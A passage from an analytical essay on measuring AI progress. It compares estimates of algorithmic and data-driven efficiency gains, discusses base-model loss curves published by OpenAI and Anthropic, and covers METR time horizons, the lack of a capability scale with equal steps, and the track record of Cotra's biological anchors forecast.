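Published estimates of progress range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. The study used models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of a combined test score, it identified the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The weighted average across levels was a 60-fold gain per year, and the median was 16-fold.

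The method is sensitive to individual models. Rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, by the available estimates, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. The line at that level is still steep without Grok 3. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

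Catch-up rates are high partly because a later model can learn from an earlier one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger model, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Catch-up rates are therefore a reasonable measure of how fast a capability spreads, but a poor measure of how much better a developer could do with a fixed amount of compute and no stronger model to copy.

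*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar contrast between leaders and followers in data on 809 models. The compute that major developers needed for a fixed, fairly low score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold. Among the best models, however, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from an almost 5,000-fold increase in compute. Progress shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 a year.

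Those percentages split the contribution of data between compute and efficiency, so they don't show how much progress came from data and how much from algorithms. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × N × D, so more tokens (growth in n, in the product rule) count as compute. Higher-quality tokens count as efficiency, along with better methods and stronger teacher models.

Byrnes, whose comparison of people and machines appeared in the previous section, examined three headline rates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). They seem to agree, since they imply that the compute or cost needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the figures measure different things:

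- The 8 months come from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Byrnes accepts the explanation that much of this gain came from using the Transformer at larger scales.
- The 6 months come from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of them drops from 60 to 40 per cent of their capacity, and its engineers bring it back to 60. If the engineers' work counts as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and the company also counts the full capacity of the new chips, the product is too high.
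- The 7.5 months refer to the cost of running a model, not training it. Byrnes attributes most of this to small models trained on the outputs of better and better large ones.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. He stresses that he has no experience of training language models. As a check, he considers nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance for $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. These factors are guesses chosen to show that his account is possible, but those for algorithms and data are not far from the 3.7 and 12.0 that Dwarkesh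 and Han later measured.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh and Han | Model recipes, small models | 1.24× |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithm since 2018, without the Transformer | About 1.3× |
| Dwarkesh and Han | Recipes and web data, small models | 1.57× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large budgets | 2.1× |
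| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, knowledge test | About 3.4× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

The rates rise as the estimates cover more. The narrowest covers only the recipe, and broader ones successively add better text, larger budgets, training after pretraining, and help from stronger models. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from what is being measured rather than from the facts. Byrnes could be right about the learning algorithm while MIRI is also right about catch-up.

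Some of the spread comes from weak data. Three methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. The estimates also depend on the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent it halved every 0.67 months, which, taken literally, is a 250,000-fold gain per year. The same paper found that better algorithms relieved shortages of compute more than shortages of data, which is another reason not to use a compute-efficiency figure as e.

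Ho finds his own best guess, that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, hard to reconcile with how little the methods seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, although both models are Transformers. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale each explain part of this, but he is not convinced that together they explain all of it. He favours better data as the explanation for progress since early 2025, because models kept improving without much growth in training compute.

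### Does progress depend on data from human experts?

"Data" in this debate can mean filtered web pages or examples that experts are paid to write. Dwarkesh's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is mostly about the second kind. Companies now earn billions of dollars a year supplying expert examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Dwarkesh's evidence that data drive progress is that open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't get the model's architecture or training settings that way. He argues that catching up would be harder if progress depended on those secret methods.

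I don't think this follows. A model's answers reflect the data, compute and algorithms that went into it, so a competitor who trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of all three without knowing the methods. Fast catch-up is good evidence that training on a model's answers is an easy way to copy a capability, but it doesn't show how the leading company first produced that capability.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagrees with Dwarkesh about how much the experts matter. He estimates that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. He believes AI progress would have been less than 25 per cent slower if each company had held its spending on expert-made examples at about $100 million a year. He thinks practice tasks have improved since 2024 mainly because researchers know better which tasks to build and because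 AI systems do much of the building. He adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to write examples, yet its models keep improving in mathematics and security.

Dwarkesh replied that oil is only about 1.5 per cent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a fair objection to judging importance by spending alone, but Greenblatt's claim is about having less expert data, not losing all of it.

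A rough way to test his claim is to assume that an input's influence on progress equals its share of spending. If data's share is 5 per cent, spending 1 per cent less on data slows progress by 0.05 per cent. Spending ratios of 20 to 1 and 10 to 1 give data a share of about 5 and 9 per cent. If a company cut its data spending from $1 billion to $100 million and the same relationship held throughout, progress would slow by between 10 and 19 per cent, which is within Greenblatt's limit.

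The assumption favors him, though, because it lets compute and researchers replace the missing experts at a steady rate, which may not be possible for some skills. Dwarkesh also notes that it is easier to buy more compute than more good data, so a small share of spending on data could partly reflect a shortage. His strongest example is programming. He doubts that anyone could have turned GPT-3.5 into a good programmer in 2022 without human experts. That is compatible with Greenblatt's view that further experts add little now that models can build many of the tasks themselves.

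Dwarkesh and Han's experiment can't settle the matter, because it didn't test examples written by paid experts. Their newer collections are mostly better selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Greenblatt would count the step from OpenWebText to a collection such as FineWeb as an algorithmic improvement, since researchers find better filters by running experiments, not by having experts write anything. By that convention, the 12-fold gain from data is algorithmic, as is the 3.7-fold gain from recipes, so the experiment doesn't separate data from algorithms.

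The distinction affects which kinds of progress could continue. AI systems may be able to find better filters on their own, but selecting among the same pages can only help so much. Greenblatt proposes a more direct test, in which one version of a recent model would be trained with current post-pretraining methods and very few expert examples, and another with 2024 methods and a great many. He expects the first to do quite well.

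### Do resources and efficiency contribute equally?

In *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Erdil observes that estimates often attribute about equal shares of a field's progress to using more resources and to using them better. He and Besiroglu attributed 60 per cent of the improvement in computer vision between 2012 and 2022 to more compute and data and 40 per cent to better algorithms. The best chess programs of 1997 had a rating of about 2,500. Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have reached about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997 and about 3,400 on one from 2015, so better software added about 500 points and better hardware about 400. Studies of economic growth in China and India often find a similar balance between more capital per worker and higher productivity.

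Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress on Atari games to more samples and the rest to other factors, which also fits the pattern. This is the closest of these cases to a division between n and e.

Erdil offers a simple growth model as an explanation. Performance is a product of factors, such as n × e, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each factor F grows through investment I according to a rule from the economist Charles Jones, which can be written as

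growth rate of F = θ × I^λ / F^φ.

Here θ is a constant, λ describes how much faster progress gets when investment rises, and φ describes how much harder progress gets as F improves. For F to grow at a steady rate, I^λ/F^φ has to stay constant, so F must grow λ/φ times as fast as I. The ratio λ/φ is the factor's return to investment, r. If developers always divide their budget in the best way, investment in every factor grows at the same rate, and each factor contributes to growth in proportion to its r.

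If investment grows by 50 per cent a year, with r = 1 for samples and r = 0.5 for efficiency, then samples (n) grow by 50 per cent a year and efficiency (e) by 22 per cent. Efficiency then accounts for a third of the growth in n × e, measured on a logarithmic scale. The split would be even only if the two values of r were equal.

The weakness of this explanation is that it replaces one coincidence with another, because nothing in the model makes the returns equal. Erdil acknowledges this and calls the explanation speculative. He does find one case where separate estimates match. In the United States, both capital and productivity seem to have an r of about 0.3.

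The evidence from language models fits the pattern only loosely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so efficiency accounted for 38 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. With the 3,360-fold total from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, its share would be 33 per cent. Mertens and colleagues' factors of 7.5 for efficiency and 5,000 for compute give 19 per cent, though they leave out whatever was specific to each company. The pattern is hard to refute because Erdil counts even a 75 to 25 split, which appears in some estimates for China, as comparable contributions.

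A bigger problem is that an even split may not mean anything when the gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption that capability is algorithmic quality times training compute, C = A × T, with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

In this formula, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 10, so C rises from 1 to 100. If compute grows first, C rises from 1 to 10, and the better algorithms then raise it from 10 to 100, so each seems to have contributed half. If the algorithms improve first, C stays at 1 until compute grows, and the whole gain is attributed to compute. The start and end points are the same in both cases, so the split depends only on the order in which the changes are counted.

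The chess comparison has the same gap. It includes the old software on old hardware and the new software on both, but not the old software on the hardware of 2015. If Stockfish makes better use of a fast computer than the programs of 1997 would have, upgrading the hardware first would credit hardware with fewer than 400 points and software with more than 500. Dwarkesh and Han trained every combination of recipe and data, so they could check for this at one budget. Researchers who only have records of released models can't check, because nobody trained a 2019 recipe with the compute of 2025.

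## From prediction loss to usable skill

Where the product rule works, it gives an amount of effective data, and a learning curve converts that amount into a loss. Forecasters usually want to know something else, such as whether a model can repair a large program without help. Answering that requires two more conversions, from loss to test scores and from test scores to useful work, and neither is linear.

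Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, while a test score depends only on how many answers are right. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first always gives the correct answer a probability of 51 per cent, so it gets every question right with a loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct answer 99 per cent on nine questions out of ten and 20 per cent on the tenth. Its loss is 0.17, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, can be unsuitable for choosing between transformers.

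A smooth improvement in prediction can also produce a jump in test scores when a task has many steps and one mistake spoils the result, as in the 20-step example in the section on reinforcement learning. Scores plateau because of the limits of the test. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4, but GPT-4o then reached only 88.7 and GPT-4.1 only 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

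A program's value at work can also jump as its test scores improve. If checking a bookkeeping entry takes as long as making it, a program that is right 90 per cent of the time saves the firm nothing, because somebody has to check every entry. Once the program is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking, it saves almost the whole cost of making the entries.

Some forecasters make these conversions explicit. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well language models perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some methods predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a rating from human judges or a common factor behind many test scores, and then use it to predict the agent's score. Loss could also serve as the intermediate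 measure, but until November 2026 the leading companies rarely published it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's account of the data, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates.

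GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then barely fell for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that the steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

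Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They left the unreleased model out and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

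Converting these losses back into effective data requires the floor, which OpenAI did not give. The next table shows the conversion for the fall from 0.902, the loss of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The conversion uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 and leaves out any effect of model size. That exponent comes from web text, and the one for program code may differ.

| Assumed floor | Rise in effective data |
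|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 3.3× |
| 0.7 | 26× |

The same published numbers are therefore compatible with a small gain or a very large one. The change of pace in February 2026 is easier to interpret because the reducible loss was the same just before and just after it. The loss began to fall 7.1 times as steeply, so effective data grew 7.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, whatever the floor. Growth of 17 per cent a year, for instance, would have become a tripling each year. With steady growth the decline should have slowed, since each doubling of effective data removes the same share of a shrinking reducible loss.

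Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Date | Loss | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 0.018 |
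| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, as Techkoll reports, but finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

The strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Across three unreleased models, loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, a rate of about 0.052 a year, which is faster than any fall in the table. Mixing released and unreleased models probably exaggerates the acceleration, because released models are plotted at their launch, perhaps months after training ended, while unreleased models have no such delay.

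### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Having solved its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply the improvements it had accumulated and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for further, larger runs. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

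This would make the seven-fold steepening a poor guide to the future, because a backlog can only be cleared once. The steepening could also mean that AI systems have begun to speed up pretraining research. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects that this could bring a burst of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. Both explanations could be true, and a loss curve looks the same whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

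Part of the shape may also come from the measurement, a possibility Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI says that its sample of code is small. One of Ord's objections is that newer models train on more code, so they would predict OpenAI's code better even if they had improved less at everything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 study of models that anyone can download, found that losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together. That makes the objection less worrying, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

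Another doubt concerns how a model's software cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed the method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the new tokens contain 10 per cent more text on average, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 10 per cent higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.82 in the old tokens. In that case GPT-4o was a real improvement on GPT-4, and the lack of progress before 2026 is only apparent.

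These data can't separate the effects of more text, better text, more compute and better learning, because OpenAI published only one loss per model, without the number of tokens or parameters or the amount of compute. In the middle row of the earlier table, effective data rose 3.3-fold. OpenAI might have used 3.3 times as many tokens with the same efficiency, the same number of tokens 3.3 times as efficiently, or 1.8 times as many tokens 1.8 times as efficiently. It might also have trained a larger model, which the calculation ignores. Separating these explanations would take an experiment like Dwarkesh and Han's, using old and new training recipes on old and new data, but at a far larger scale.

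Anthropic has disclosed slightly more about compute. According to 机器之心, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. That is at most a thirtieth of what Dwarkesh's rough figures imply for the largest current models, but those figures overstate the compute of any model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

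Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress for Anthropic's gains and considers a model's total training compute a much worse guide to its capability than its loss. This is evidence against the view that ever larger training runs explain those gains. It doesn't show how much came from better training text and how much from better learning methods, since "algorithmic progress" usually covers both. The compute figure for a single training run also leaves out the compute used for the experiments that led to it and for generating synthetic data.

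### Similar loss, different skill

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 gives the clearest evidence of what base-model loss doesn't measure. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small score differences between the two companies' models mean little.

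| Model | Loss, on its company's own text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Epoch's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so the rise equals about 16 months of progress if the two versions of the index have the same scale. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* suggests why the losses are so similar. Most of OpenAI's models are modifications of a few base models, and OpenAI makes reasoning models by training a base model further, including with reinforcement learning, after the point at which it measures the loss.

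The table also shows that a model with lower loss can score worse. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking them by loss would misidentify the more capable model.

Loss is still a useful predictor of skill. Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their base models' loss and their release dates. Together, these explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52 per cent of the progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) came without any improvement in loss.

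The release date in this calculation stands for everything apart from loss that changed over time. That includes better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training on the answers of stronger models, so the 52 per cent doesn't measure any one of them alone. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

Progress on loss and progress on capability accelerated at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's base-model loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration. METR tentatively suggested on 5 December, as described by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use a long output. On both indexes, a model can reason for thousands of tokens and find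 and correct its mistakes. Loss measures each prediction without that chance for correction, and overfeed.news notes OpenAI's statement that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

One of Epoch AI's results fits this explanation. Epoch checked four measures for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found one in three of them. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

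The timing also varies between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by developer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with research, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

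Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a weak basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds, and a limit on loss would push companies to rely on reinforcement learning even more. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, since customers don't pay for a low loss. If companies adopted such limits, published losses would also become less reliable evidence for forecasters.

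### Time horizons as chains of subtasks

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure something closer to useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works. AXRP's episode *47* (2026) discusses a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which would mean that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long.

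Oliver Sourbut, whose three factors of research came up in the section on reinforcement learning, has proposed a mechanism that connects this measure to data. A task is a chain of subtasks, and the model fails at each one with probability h. To complete a task with s subtasks, it has to get through all of them, which happens with probability

(1 − h)^s.

Setting this to one half gives

s = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h),

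which is roughly 0.69/h when h is small. If h is 2 per cent, the model reaches its halfway point at about 34 subtasks. Longer tasks take people more time because they contain more subtasks, so the number of subtasks stands in for time.

Sourbut then supposes that h falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data. Nobody has measured the exponent. If it is 0.5, ten times as much data divides h by the square root of ten, which lowers it from 2 per cent to 0.63 per cent and moves the halfway point to about 109 subtasks. A steady fall in h produces an uneven rise in success on any particular task. With 100 subtasks, the model would succeed 13 per cent of the time at first, 53 per cent after the first tenfold increase in data and 82 per cent after the second.

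The product rule holds in this model, because using relevant data twice as efficiently has the same effect on h as doubling the amount. But Sourbut expects practice in software and mathematics to be of little relevance to medical discovery or handling objects, so each field would have its own n, and the total number of training tokens would not predict the horizon in any of them.

Only the first half of the model has been fitted to results. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per unit of task length fits METR's data reasonably well. A chance that declines as the task goes on fits about as well. The second half, that h reflects gaps in experience and falls as a power of relevant data, is Sourbut's best guess.

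The choice between the two matters a great deal for useful work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The table shows how long a task such a model could do at higher success rates. The last column assumes the decline follows a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.7.

| Required success rate | Constant chance of failure | Declining chance of failure |
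|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |

A firm that needs 99 per cent reliability without checking the model's work would get only minutes of dependable work from a model with a horizon of more than a day.

METR's latest trend gives a rough test of the second half. Kinniment and colleagues find that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. For horizons to grow that fast, relevant effective data would have to grow 100-fold a year if the exponent is 0.5, or tenfold if it is 1. Sourbut guessed that practice on automatically checked tasks was growing perhaps tenfold a year, and expected horizons to grow more slowly once companies could no longer sustain that. METR's fitted trend shows no sign of a slowdown.

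The individual figures are less clear. The longest horizon rose 4.8-fold in eight months, from about an hour in March 2025 to 4 hours 50 minutes that November. It then rose 5.6-fold in twelve months, to 27 hours, which would be slower growth. But the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the second rise is hard to interpret. Because nobody has counted the relevant data, a defender of the model can choose an exponent to suit either trend.

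*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a sharper test of the assumption that the number of subtasks in a task is proportional to the time it takes a human. It uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Under the simple subtask model, a system that completes half of the 30-minute tasks should complete 93 per cent of the 3-minute ones, because they have a tenth as many subtasks. The estimates don't fit this prediction, because difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of time, so the model may still be useful for longer tasks, which matter more for forecasts.

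The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allows for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the rate of growth than about the length of task a model can do today.

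### No capability scale has equal steps

The Epoch index has recently risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while time horizons have grown tenfold a year. Both measures describe much the same models, yet progress looks steady on a graph of the index and explosive on a graph of time horizons. A graph shows the pace of progress accurately only if equal distances on its axis represent equal amounts of capability, and no existing measure has that property.

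A temperature rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, because physics gives the degree a meaning independent of any thermometer. A point on the capability index has no such independent meaning, so equal differences in score need not be equal differences in capability. The zero of the index is also arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores doesn't show how much more capable one model is than another. o3's score of 149 is 17 per cent higher than GPT-4o's 127, but subtracting 100 from every score would make it 81 per cent higher without changing the models' ranking or the differences between their scores.

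The size of each step on the index also depends partly on the choice of curve. The index assumes that a model's test score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its capability rises. On that curve, going from 50 to 73 per cent takes about the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95. If the index used the cumulative bell curve instead, which has almost the same shape, the second step would be about a fifth smaller than the first. New tests can distort the scale further, because their developers design them to challenge current models.

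Time horizons have natural units, but equal increases in hours aren't equal gains in capability. If they were, the step from 4 hours 50 minutes to 27 hours would be more than four times as large as all earlier progress combined. A logarithmic scale counts every doubling equally, but Fithian's results show that this is also wrong. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

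Loss is the most precise of these measures because it is defined exactly in terms of probability, but its relation to skill is no more regular than theirs. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki associates the breakthroughs in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. When the chart came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A fall of 0.02 could enable models to work in a new field or make no visible difference.

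Skill could be measured in money, since every dollar is worth the same, but the dollar value of a model's work also depends on what other suppliers offer. If one model does $100 worth of work a day and its successor does $200 worth, the successor is twice as valuable. If a competitor then releases an equally good model, the price of the work may halve overnight without any change in what the successor can do.

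Despite these problems, a model that beats another across a wide range of tests is probably better. Claims about the speed of progress are not reliable, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a steady rise into an acceleration. "Twice as capable" therefore has no fixed meaning, but "half as many failures per subtask" and "twice the time horizon" do. In the subtask model with an exponent of 0.5, a 20-fold increase in relevant effective data cuts the failure rate per subtask about 4.5-fold and lengthens the time horizon by about the same factor, but neither result can be converted into a multiple of general capability.

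## Using data and efficiency to forecast AI progress

The product rule can be used for forecasting because the growth factors of data and efficiency also multiply. In a hypothetical example, training data grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and sample efficiency by a factor of 1.5, so effective data grow by a factor of 3.75. With a data exponent β of 0.28, the reducible loss is multiplied each year by 3.75^(−0.28), or 0.69, a reduction of about 31 per cent. If the data stop growing but efficiency continues to improve at the same rate, the yearly factor is 1.5^(−0.28), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent.

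To predict when a new ability will arrive, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much effective data it requires, such as 1,000 times today's amount. The waiting time is the logarithm of that multiple divided by the logarithm of the growth factor.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of effective data | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and efficiency both grow | 3.75× | 5.2 | 7.0 |
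| Data stop growing | 1.5× | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| Data stop growing, efficiency grows 3 times a year | 3× | 6.3 | 8.4 |

A tenfold error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by less than two years when growth is fast and by almost six when it is slow. An error in the growth rate can shift the date by more than a decade, which is roughly what happened to the best-known forecast of this kind.

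### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's losses, when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the background. Cotra's main scenarios estimated the cost of training such a system as a product:

training computation = samples × horizon × operations per second

- Samples: the sample complexity of a model of the required size, extrapolated from existing learning curves.
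- Horizon: how many seconds the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well.
- Operations per second: how much computation the model does while acting, estimated from the human brain.

Suppose a brain-like model does 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^13 samples. If a sample lasts one second, training takes 10^29 operations. If it lasts an hour, training takes 3.6 × 10^32. Cotra considered sample lengths from seconds to years, added other estimates, including one based on the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. Cotra then compared this requirement with the expected growth of effective compute and got a date in the 2050s.

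Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how this turned out, using a 2025 report card in which John Crox checked Tom Davidson's updated version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress, which was forecast at 30 per cent a year but which Epoch AI put at 200 per cent.

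The low figure came mainly from OpenAI's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Cotra lowered the estimate further, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and efficiency gains are usually larger on harder targets.

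According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moved its date from 2043 to 2030. This correction is uncertain, though, because the 200 per cent figure is itself an estimate. It matches the threefold yearly gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but researchers have since disputed how much of that gain comes from invention and how much from better data or larger scale.

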